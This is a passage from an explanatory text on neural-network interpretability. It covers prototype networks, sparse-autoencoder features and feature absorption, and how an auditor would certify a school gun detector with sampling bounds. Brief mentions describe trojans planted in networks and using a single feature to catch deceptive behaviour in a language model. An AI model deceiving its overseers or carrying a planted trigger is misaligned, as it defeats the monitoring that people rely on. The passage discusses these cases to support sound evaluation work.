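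An inspector who opened the stored prototypes would have found correctly labeled patches of real birds, and the network did compare new pictures with them, so Premises 1 and 2 would both have held. But the display didn't show that the network judged a bird's head to be similar partly because of how the image file had been saved. A gun detector could have the same problem if its handgun pictures came from compressed files on the web and its other pictures came straight from school cameras. It might then miss handguns on those cameras, even if all twelve of its stored examples were perfect.

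Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They also found that ProtoPNets became more robust but lost some accuracy when training included altered pictures.

Both experiments used pictures that researchers had altered. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used ordinary pictures in 19 online studies with 50 people each. In some of them, people rated how similar a stored prototype was to the part of a new picture that the network had matched with it. One of the networks, ProtoTree, classifies a picture through a series of yes-or-no comparisons with prototypes. People's ratings of its matches had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

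For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation. On their measure, agreement would appear as a negative correlation, and the two results were −0.25 and −0.52. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what a comparison of about ten points would give. Moderate agreement between people and ProtoPNet is therefore quite possible, but the study was too small to detect it.

The same studies tested whether the explanations helped people judge the networks' answers. People who saw ProtoPNet's matches believed 73 percent of its correct answers but also 54 percent of its wrong ones. Participants who had to pick the right answer from explanations for four possible answers succeeded 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Most participants were not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that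 they would have to rely on the explanations.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticized this design because people understand the steps of a rating scale differently and because Kim and colleagues had tested prototypes on only one set of pictures. In their own experiments, people saw two prototypes, or two matches, at a time and said whether one, both or neither was good. The pictures showed birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals.

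| Network | Prototypes that people accepted | Matches that people found similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

The first row closely matches the auditor's problem. People who saw only TesNet's stored prototypes accepted 95 percent of them as relevant, recognizable parts of the animal or car. But when they also saw what the network had matched with such prototypes in new pictures, they found only 43 percent of the matches similar. That figure is rough, because some people may have rejected a match only because its outline was slightly off. Still, the gap between the two columns is too large for outlines alone to explain, so checking the stored images (premise 2) is a poor substitute for checking the matches (premise 3).

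Davoodi and colleagues also suggest that the gap exists because training rewards a network for telling categories apart, not for finding good matches. TesNet reached about 88 percent accuracy with only one prototype for each of the seven animal groups, although the matches were very poor. A picture of a fox only has to be closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if it is far from all seven.

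Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes and concluded that the difference between human and computed similarity "remains unresolved". Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, argue that the size of this difference depends on the pictures. Bird photographs suit patch matching because nearly every one contains a head, a wing and a tail. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the same parts recur less reliably, and the prototypes that older networks select may not clearly match the picture. Footage from a school corridor, where guns are small, moving and half hidden, is probably more like CIFAR-10.

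### What the display leaves out

ProtoPNet computes its answer from stored prototypes, so Premise 1 seemed to hold for it. But a stored prototype is a list of numbers, and the inspector sees a picture that a program has made to represent it. To make this picture, the program measures how strongly each of the 49 patches in the source photograph matches the prototype and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5 percent of pixels with the strongest match.

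Such a rectangle can mislead. Davoodi and colleagues show a case in which the strongest responses lay in the background on different sides of the subject, so the rectangle around them included part of the subject. An inspector would naturally assume that the prototype represented the subject. In their experiments, they instead drew an outline that closely followed the strong responses.

Even an accurate outline may not show everything the network used. The encoder combines information from neighboring areas, so a patch's numbers can depend on pixels outside it. Elhadri and colleagues describe a test that changes a picture's background and measures whether a prototype's response changes too. If it does, the response depended on more than the highlighted part. Colamonaco and colleagues avoid most of this problem by blacking out the rest of the picture before the encoder receives the part.

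A prototype's image also doesn't show how the network uses the prototype's score. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small network with four prototypes that told handwritten zeros from all other digits with 99.83 percent accuracy. One prototype's image was a clear zero, but its weights, scaled to add up to 100 percent, were 66 percent for "other digits" and 34 percent for "zero".

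The 12 test pictures closest to this prototype were all well-formed zeros, and the network classified them all correctly. This network multiplies its weights by distances, not similarity scores, so a prototype adds almost nothing to the total for a picture very close to it, and the other three prototypes determine the result. For pictures farther away, the zero-like prototype pushes the result toward "zero", which is the reverse of what its image suggests.

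The example is limited to one prototype in a small network for a simple task, and anyone who looked at the weights would see the problem. ProtoPNet is also less likely to have reversed prototypes, because each one starts with a positive weight for its own species and a negative weight for all the others. But an auditor who sees only twelve images under the heading "handgun" cannot tell whether a match with each image counts for or against that label, or by how much, and so should also ask for the weights.

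In the same study, the researchers also filled a network's prototype layer with random numbers, kept them fixed, and trained the rest of the network around them. This network became about as accurate as the one with learned prototypes. Its random prototypes also produced sharp images of digits, because the part of the network that draws the images had learned to turn them into digits. A sharp, recognizable image is therefore weak evidence that the stored numbers captured anything about the category before the rest of the network adapted to them.

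Baniecki and Biecek (2025) report in *Birds look like cars* that a network's prototypes can be unrelated to its task while its accuracy stays high.

Elhadri and colleagues note that retraining a network often produces different prototypes, because training involves chance. An auditor's approval of twelve images would therefore not apply to the next version of the detector, even if the developer trained it on the same pictures.

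### Predicting a network's answers from its prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues got a much more encouraging result when they showed people a picture, the ten prototypes that matched it best, and the matching regions, and asked them to guess the network's answer. People guessed correctly 96.0 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and 92.9 percent for TesNet. Defenders of prototypes can cite this as evidence that people understand the classifier.

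The task was easier than it sounds, however, because each prototype came with a category number and a percentage showing how strongly it matched. A participant could have added up the percentages for each category and given the right answer without looking at any images. Davoodi and colleagues also used only cases in which the ten best prototypes were enough to produce the network's answer. Participants had the most trouble with ProtoPool, where one prototype can belong to several categories, and predicted only 48.8 percent of its answers. When limited to its ten best prototypes, ProtoPool kept just 12 percent of its original answers on bird pictures.

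The result does show that people can follow the weighted vote in step 5 once they have the similarity scores. This could help a school official reviewing an alert. If the screen showed that the detector had matched a bag of chips with the stored picture of a pistol's grip, the official might see the mistake at once. However, participants in the studies by Kim and colleagues often believed wrong answers that came with such explanations. Unlike the official, the auditor would also have to predict the similarity scores.

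*DisParQ* (2026) uses a test closer to the auditor's task. It asked 120 people two kinds of question about prototypes. The first was whether the image regions belonging to a prototype all show the same part. The second was where in a picture the network would locate a given prototype, with the network's own choice as the correct answer. Answering the second kind depends on whether the person and the network agree about what the prototype resembles, so nobody can do it by adding up percentages.

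### Training networks toward human resemblance

If the two kinds of resemblance differ, developers can try to change the network's. PIP-Net, which Meike Nauta and other researchers introduced in 2023, does this by training on pairs of pictures. A program makes two versions of the same photograph, for example by shifting it slightly or changing its colors, and training penalizes the network if it assigns corresponding places in the two versions to different prototypes. For one such place, the penalty is

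−log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ list how strongly the place belongs to each prototype in the two versions. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose there are two prototypes. If both versions give 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second, the sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.2. If the second version reverses the two values, the sum falls to 0.18 and the penalty rises to about 1.7. Over many photographs, the network learns to assign similar values despite changes that people ignore.

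Training on altered pictures addresses the cause of the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found, but only for the kinds of change the developers include. A network trained on shifted and recolored pictures may still respond to compression marks. The developers have to think of compression to include it in training, just as an auditor would have to think of it to check for it.

PIP-Net can also return no class when no prototype matches well. The formula for "red" lacked such a cutoff. A gun detector with one would not have to classify every unfamiliar object according to its nearest stored example.

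Inspecting prototypes can expose shortcuts that a network has learned. Elhadri and colleagues report that a PIP-Net trained to tell harmless skin lesions from cancerous ones had a prototype for harmless lesions that showed colored patches. The patches had nothing to do with the skin, but the network used them as a shortcut because they appeared only in photographs of harmless lesions. The shortcut would have raised its accuracy on similar photographs, but a doctor who looked at the prototype could see the problem immediately.

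This case differs from the compression experiment only in that people can see colored patches. Inspection can reveal a bad reason for a decision when the reason is visible in the stored example. A disturbing prototype is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but a normal-looking one is much weaker evidence that everything is right, because it would still look normal with compression marks.

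Kim and Ha instead require their network to use its stored examples to reconstruct the input picture as well as to classify it, which should favor examples that look like the input. Across five sets of pictures, the examples it selected were on average 17 percent more similar to the input than those of an earlier network. Programs rather than people measured this similarity, so the result depends on how well those programs imitate human judgment. Looser settings raised the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 97.4 percent but made its examples somewhat less similar to the input.

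People can also correct prototypes directly. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flagged prototypes whose image patches seemed to show more than one thing and sorted the patches into two groups. The system then split each flagged prototype in two, and the users judged whether the new ones were more consistent. The users' sense of resemblance therefore influences the network. But Elhadri and colleagues warn that such feedback can lower accuracy when a network's useful features don't match human intuition, and that careless or hostile feedback can damage the network.

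### Finding out what drives a match

Another option is to leave the network as it is and measure what its similarity scores depend on. Elhadri and colleagues recommend changing one property of a picture at a time, such as its color, and checking whether the prototype still responds. Nauta and colleagues developed this method for color, shape and texture, among other properties. In its simplest form, the importance of a property is the drop in the score:

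importance = g(original picture) − g(changed picture)

Suppose a pistol scores 4.0 against one of the detector's stored handguns. If changing the pistol's color in the image lowers the score only to 3.9, but distorting its outline lowers it to 1.2, the match depends mostly on outline. The auditor has good reason to worry that the detector might mistake a cordless drill with the same outline for a handgun.

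Elhadri and colleagues compare changing the picture with asking a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures in words, to explain a match. The model might write that both pictures show a black grip with a trigger guard. That would be easy to read, but it would report what the vision-language model detects in the pictures, not what the detector responded to. Changing the picture tests the detector itself. Another network, LucidPPN, is designed to learn color separately from shape and texture, though it leaves shape and texture combined.

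These measurements show the auditor part of the similarity rule, which the stored images leave out. But each one applies only to a particular picture and prototype. A detector might rely on outline for a pistol in plain view and on the position of a hand for one that is half hidden. Either of two properties can also be enough to keep the score high, so that it hardly drops until both change. Someone also has to choose which properties to test. In the compression experiment, changing the birds' colors and outlines would not have exposed the marks, but saving each picture at a different quality and comparing the scores would have.

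## Strongly activating examples as evidence about internal features

Most neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, don't store prototypes. To find out what one part of such a network responds to, an auditor usually collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and names the part after whatever those inputs have in common.

### Neurons, features and their names

The simplest part to examine is a neuron, a unit that computes one number, its activation, from each input. If the ten sentences with the highest activations all mention cooking, a researcher might call it a cooking neuron. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for better units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write it in two steps:

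f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the list of activations in one layer of the original network, and f is a much longer list whose entries are the features. The W and b terms are learned numbers, and σ is a function that, in the simplest version, turns negative values into 0. Training pushes the reconstruction â toward a while keeping most entries of f at 0. A feature fires on an input if its value is above 0.

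According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, of which fewer than 1 percent fire on any one input. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" would get a name like "mathematics", and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" would get a name like "typos". Nobody can read the examples for so many features, so one language model usually writes the names and another grades them.

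Premise 1 of the argument for certification, that the displayed examples are the ones the classifier uses, is false here because the network doesn't use the sentences about cooking when it processes an input. If the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, the original network runs without the feature too. The auditor needs a different premise, that the examples are representative of the inputs that activate the feature and that the feature reflects something the network uses.

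Whereas a prototype network's stored examples help determine what its concepts mean, a feature's strongest examples are only evidence about the feature. They are also an unrepresentative sample, because the researcher chose them for their extreme activations.

### Specificity and sensitivity

An auditor who has a name for a feature can ask whether the feature fires only on that concept (specificity) and whether it fires on all of it (sensitivity):

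specificity = inputs that have the concept and make the feature fire / all inputs that make the feature fire

sensitivity = inputs that have the concept and make the feature fire / all inputs that have the concept

Doctors define specificity somewhat differently, and the sensitivity c in exemplar models is unrelated.

Suppose 1,000 out of a million messages to a chatbot ask for help with something harmful. A feature fires on 200 of them and on nothing else, so its specificity is 100 percent and its sensitivity is 20 percent. An auditor who reads its twelve strongest examples finds twelve harmful requests. If the feature fired on all 1,000, the auditor would also find twelve harmful requests, possibly the same ones. Reading more of the feature's activating examples would not reveal the 800 harmful requests it misses, because it does not fire on them.

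Activating examples provide some evidence about specificity. If three of the twelve were about gardening, "harmful requests" would be a poor name for the feature. But the strongest examples show specificity only at high activations, and the feature might also fire weakly on thousands of harmless messages.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires on pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the terms used here, four possible names for the neuron would score as follows:

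| Name | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

People who judge names only by the pictures that activate the neuron see only the specificity column, so they can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" is right. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested 18 ways of scoring names on real networks. In one test, they added wrong labels at random until about twice as many inputs carried the name. Scores based only on strongly activating inputs never fell. Five of the 18 methods reliably penalized both names that were too broad and those that were too narrow.

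### One neuron, several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) is an early warning about naming neurons from their strongest examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the ten strongest examples for each of several neurons.

The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of particular songs. In Wikipedia passages, the strongest examples were sentences that began with a date and described an event. In online novels, they were sentences about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone who saw only one of these sets could have confidently named a concept for the neuron. On average, the neurons showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

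Bolukbasi and colleagues then replaced the neurons with random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the neurons' activations. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. There were only 25 to 33 sets of each kind, but 14 percent is far below the other two figures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that in this setting a convincing description does not distinguish a neuron from a random direction.

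The explanation is partly geometric. The sentences that lie farthest in a given direction in BERT's latent space tend to be close together, and nearby sentences resemble one another. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences differ from one collection to another. In the same way, the ten most northerly houses in a town are probably neighbors and may look alike. The ten most northerly houses in another town may look alike in some other way, and neither group shows what "north" means. Some annotators were also much more inclined to see patterns than others.

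Sparse autoencoders are meant to find directions, called features, that are more meaningful than neurons, but the choice of text still affects what researchers conclude about them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models describe features and grade the descriptions while the researchers varied the text collection, the random draw of examples and other details. The draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation in one kind of grade on a small model, compared with less than 7 percent for the autoencoder's design. Under most grading methods, the ten best-scoring features from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

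This is a milder problem than the one in BERT. By automatic measures, the descriptions stayed similar even when the grades changed, so what changed was mainly which features seemed well explained. Some differences between collections may also be genuine, since a feature can be specialized for computer code. But the grades also differed between two collections of general web text, which specialization can't easily explain. An auditor who names a gun detector's feature from product photographs should therefore check the name against corridor footage.

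### How often features miss similar cases

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features fire on new texts that resemble their examples. For each feature, they took four steps:

1. They searched 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for passages that activate the feature, and kept 15. Ten were the strongest, and they drew the other five at random, favoring stronger ones.
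2. They asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new passages like these.
3. They ran the new passages through the original network and the autoencoder.
4. They recorded the share of new passages on which the feature fired.

GPT-4.1-mini received the examples but no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such descriptions were sometimes too general.

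The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores (0.9 or more out of 1), 82 (about 6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2 percent) at 0.2 or less. Chance variation with ten passages can't explain many of these cases. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the passages were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less.

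To check whether the generated passages were simply bad imitations, people compared 102 passages with features' examples without knowing where each passage came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79 percent as indistinguishable from its examples and only one passage as unrelated. For the 24 passages that had activated a feature, 83 percent were rated indistinguishable. The raters also judged all 16 passages written for other features to be weakly related or unrelated, so they were not approving everything. One of the researchers helped with the ratings, but the hidden labels make bias unlikely. As with prototype networks, a network can respond differently to inputs that look alike to people.

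The results cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues sampled. They dropped features that were too rare to supply 15 examples, and features that failed to fire on more than a tenth of their own examples after shortening. When they compared autoencoders of different sizes, the second filter removed 51 percent of the features they evaluated at a width of about 65,000 and 79 percent at a width of a million. The remaining features may be simpler and more common than the rest. The worst scores are also open to some doubt. Eight features with high interpretability scores never fired on the new passages, but for three of them this may be because the passages began with the crucial words, without any context before them.

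Wider autoencoders had lower sensitivity on average, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. Tian and colleagues found the same trend across seven types of autoencoder.

A feature can score high on this test and still not respond to everything its name covers, because the test only measures sensitivity to passages like the examples. If all 15 examples of a "harmful requests" feature are about explosives, the new passages will be too, and the feature could score 100 percent even if it does not activate on any request for help with fraud.

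*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether features that fire on a sentence also fire on a paraphrase of it. The study used autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to 0. In GPT-2, an older language model, it compared an autoencoder with 3,072 features and a k of 32 with one that had 12,288 features and a k of 128. Rare features, which fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, had a sensitivity of 0.650 in the smaller autoencoder and 0.585 in the larger one. The sensitivity of common features stayed above 0.95.

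Huang and colleagues then varied the autoencoder's width and k, the number of active features, separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered rare features' sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points on average, while changing the width made little difference. Tian and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with sensitivity lower in wider autoencoders and higher in those with more active features. Both results could be right, because the studies used different models and tests, and Huang and colleagues separated out the rare features.

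In the autoencoders that Huang and colleagues studied, a feature can become inactive because others narrowly outrank it. One feature ranked 128th on a sentence, just high enough to stay active, but 155th on a paraphrase. A training method that protects such rankings raised rare features' sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on new sentences. The features were still inactive on more than two-fifths of the paraphrases, and the method did not help on the larger model Gemma 2 9B.

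### Feature absorption

Some gaps have a more systematic cause. Chanin and colleagues studied features for the first letter of a word because the right answer is easy to check. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short". Feature 1085 fired instead on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

The language model could still identify S as the first letter of "short". Setting feature 1085 to 0 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than setting any other feature to 0. After Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of feature 1085 that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, setting the feature to 0 had little effect. Feature 1085 was therefore supplying the "starts with S" information for this one word in place of the general feature. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature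 absorption".

A feature for a general property can stay off on some inputs that have the property, because training penalizes active features. Suppose that 25 percent of inputs have a general property, and 5 percent have a specific property that never occurs without the general one. With a separate feature for each, the average number of active features per input is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the specific feature also carries the general information, the general feature can stay off in those cases, and the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 with equally good reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this arrangement. When the two properties occurred independently, it learned a separate feature for each.

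"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model autoencoder tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. An inspector who read only the strongest examples for feature 6510 would see words that start with S and have no reason to suspect that the feature fails to activate on "short".

A gun detector might similarly have a "handgun" feature that doesn't activate on revolvers because a "revolver" feature activates instead. The detector could still label revolvers correctly by using the "revolver" feature. But an auditor who relied on the "handgun" feature to find handguns would miss the revolvers. Absorption is therefore mainly a danger for people who use a single feature as a detector, for example to catch deceptive behavior in a language model.

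Later work suggests that the features' names were part of the problem. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of inputs it covers, much like an extension. In 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with a given letter. That feature closely matched the letter only 5 percent of the time. For example, the feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to mean something like "b near the start". One rule for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

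Zhang and colleagues also re-examined absorption. In one autoencoder, the "s" feature missed 682 tokens that start with S. Of these, 306 activated a feature for the fragment "st", which also fired on "estanding". Almost none of the absorbing features covered a simple subset of what the general feature covered, and about half of their tokens did not start with the right letter. On this account, "starts with S" and "short" are human categories, and the autoencoder groups words somewhat differently. This suggests that the exceptions are less arbitrary than they look, though it doesn't make the feature a more reliable detector of words that start with S.

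*C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to training that treats each input separately, and reports that rewarding consistency across inputs significantly reduces absorption without worsening reconstruction.

### Checks that go beyond the strongest examples

One remedy is to sample across activation levels. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the language model that describes a feature receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five more from each quarter of the feature's activation range. A feature that responds to explosives at the top of its range and to chemistry homework lower down would then be less likely to be named "harmful requests".

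Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a check of this kind by dividing each neuron's activations into five levels and looking for words that became steadily more or less common from one level to the next. Within any one collection of text, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance, but only 1.9 percent showed it in all four collections. Most of the trends were therefore specific to some of the collections, which the researchers could see only because they had several. Examples from every level still activate the feature, however, so this kind of sampling can't measure sensitivity.

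Generated cases can reveal missing activations. They can expose silent features, like those Tian and colleagues found, and descriptions that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature whose published description was about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature, which responded instead to material about one programming language, Dart. Another feature's published description was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

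This test has the opposite weakness too. If someone names the pet neuron "dog" and generates pictures of dogs, the neuron fires on every one, and the name looks perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues found that, for this reason, scores based on generated inputs favor names that are too narrow.

Researchers can also score a description on text that doesn't activate the feature. In a common version, a language model reads the description and predicts which passages activate the feature. This can catch a description that is too broad, because the model will wrongly pick inactive passages that fit the description. Van der Ben and colleagues compared four kinds of score and found this one the most stable, though it still varied with the choice of text.

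However, inactive passages can show that a name is too broad only if some of them fit the name. Suppose a neuron responds to text about pets, its proposed name is "animal", and one passage in 1,000 mentions a wild animal. A random set of 25 inactive passages has only about a 2.5 percent chance of including one that would expose the mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues saw this effect in their tests. A score based on correlation penalized overly broad names for 99.9 percent of neurons when the sample was random, but for only 60 percent when half of the sample consisted of strongly activating inputs and the other half was random.

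*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but a similar feature fires. They play much the same role as Winston's near misses. For a "handgun" feature, they might be pictures that activate a "power tool" feature instead.

Some faults don't show up in any test of a single feature. In the *DECODE* study, Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two that each fire on some mathematical terms with no discernible difference between them. Each feature looks sensible alone, so the team's software shows similar features side by side for a person to compare.

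The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to start with examples of the concept and check whether the feature fires on them. Chanin and colleagues could count the words that feature 6510 missed because a word's spelling determines its first letter. No rule that simple determines what counts as a handgun or a harmful request, so someone has to collect and label those cases first, without looking at whether the feature fires on them.

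## What a certificate would have to show

Cases that someone has labeled without looking at a network's responses can also support a certificate for a whole detector. A certificate has to state a claim, the population of cases it covers, the error rate it tolerates, the auditor's confidence and the conditions under which it lapses. For the gun detector, it might read:

> In frames from the district's indoor cameras during school hours, version 4 of the detector misses at most 1 in 100 visible handguns, as the district defines them. The auditor has 95 percent confidence in this bound. The certificate lapses if the developer changes the software, or if the district changes its cameras or its definition.

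The twelve stored images help with some of these parts. They can improve the claim, because an auditor who finds a flare gun among them will ask whether flare guns count. They can also raise doubts about the population. If all twelve are product photographs on white backgrounds, the detector may have learned little about dim corridors. They don't help set the tolerated error rate, which depends on the harm a missed gun or a false alarm would do, and they add very little to the confidence.

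New stored images would be a sign that the detector has changed and the certificate has lapsed, but the detector can also change while the images stay the same. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues kept a network's encoder and prototypes fixed and computed many sets of weights for the final vote that performed about equally well. When a user asked the program to drop one prototype, it roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different one. Two detectors with about the same accuracy could therefore store the same twelve images and disagree about some new pictures. A certificate should identify the software by a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does.

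### One wrong example and many right ones

If one of the twelve images shows a phone and the detector works like ProtoPNet, the detector probably labels that image "handgun", because the image matches itself perfectly. That would be enough to refute the claim that the detector accepts only handguns. The claim can't be proved by adding more correct images, because the detector could still be wrong about some other picture.

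A wrong image gives the auditor a specific fault to investigate, though it doesn't refute a claim about a rate, such as one false alarm in 10,000 frames. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) describes a network that learned to recognize the crested auklet, a seabird, by a blue square that researchers had added to all the bird's training pictures. Someone with enough expertise can look at the stored prototypes and the pictures they match most strongly, and pick out the prototypes that respond to the square.

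Correct images are also evidence that a detector is sound, but usually weak evidence. Suppose that 50 of 100 detectors have a serious fault, that 15 of those 50 store an image that looks wrong, and that sound detectors never do. Inspection removes the 15 and leaves 35 faulty detectors and 50 sound ones. A detector that passes still has a 41 percent chance of being faulty, down from 50 percent before inspection.

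Finding a fault is also easier than removing it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) notes that when a user deletes a bad concept, the remaining ones may still carry some of the same information. If a network recognizes wolves by snow, for example, a prototype of a wolf's legs might respond partly to the snow around them. The paper's retraining method gives more weight to training pictures that don't fit the misleading pattern, and it improved accuracy on the group of pictures classified least accurately by up to 26 percent. An auditor should therefore retest a repaired detector rather than approve it just because the misleading image is gone.

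Stored examples can do much more when the similarity rule is known. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) studies two questions about nearest-neighbor classifiers: what is the smallest change to a case that changes its label, and which features are enough to guarantee a label. Both can be answered exactly for the leaf classifier, which assigns a leaf of length x and width y to shrub A if 2x + y < 11. The stored A leaf, 2 centimeters long and 2 wide, is √5, or about 2.2, centimeters from that boundary, so every leaf within a smaller distance of it is also labeled A. If no leaf is wider than 6 centimeters, a length of 2 centimeters guarantees the label A, because 2x + y is then at most 10.

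Examples can also establish what a concept means if someone has already ruled out most of the possible meanings, as with the test scores that earn a B. An auditor of a neural network usually has neither advantage, so they need evidence from new cases.

### How much a random sample supports

Suppose the detector gives the wrong answer on a fraction p of the population, and the auditor draws n cases at random. The chance that the detector gets them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the error rate at which such a perfect result would have only a 5 percent chance:

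(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Random cases, all correct | 95 percent upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent |

(The approximation gives 25 percent for 12 cases, and the exact formula gives 22.)

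The 95 percent describes how reliably the test rejects bad detectors. A detector that is wrong more than 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. The probability that a detector that passed is bad also depends on how common bad detectors are. Mistakes in the sample raise the bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n for one mistake and 6.3/n for two, so one mistake in 300 cases raises it from 1 percent to 1.6 percent.

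The twelve stored images don't support even the 22 percent figure in the first row, because they aren't a random sample and the network has already learned from them. The sample compression bound on error doesn't help either, because it depends on the examples outside the stored set.

A random sample of school footage will probably contain no guns, so a detector that never raises an alert would get all 300 frames right. The auditor therefore needs one sample of frames without guns, to measure false alarms, and another of frames with guns, to measure misses.

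Even a very low false alarm rate can be too high. If 7,000 cameras each supply one frame a minute for eight hours, the detector processes 3.36 million frames a day. A detector that raised no false alarms on 30,000 random frames could still raise about 336 a day in use. The test frames also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one corridor on one morning are nearly identical, so an auditor learns little more from them than from one frame.

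The bound applies to the average over all cases, so a detector can meet it and still fail on every case in some group. Suppose 1 in 200 handguns in the population is a revolver half hidden by a sleeve, and the detector misses all of these but no other gun. It has a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 random cases without a miss, and the claim that it misses at most 1 percent of handguns would be true, since it misses 0.5 percent. To get a 1 percent bound for each of ten groups separately, the auditor needs 300 cases from each group, or about 530 from each to have 95 percent confidence that all ten bounds hold at once.

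Such groups exist in practice. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial face recognition systems were significantly less accurate for women with darker skin. An auditor has to think of a group before setting aside 300 cases for it.

The bound also stops applying when conditions change, for example when the district installs new cameras. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) considers the extreme case of a trojan, a fault that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger causes a wrong answer. A method that relies on a set of pictures can reveal the trojan only if the trigger appears in them.

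### Formal guarantees for single predictions

A mathematical proof can cover unseen pictures without sampling them. ProtoPNet normally explains a label by showing the highest-scoring prototypes, often ten of them. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked whether those scores guarantee the label. They define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about a picture's latent representation that guarantees the label.

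Their example is a small network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. For one photograph, it computes these scores:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

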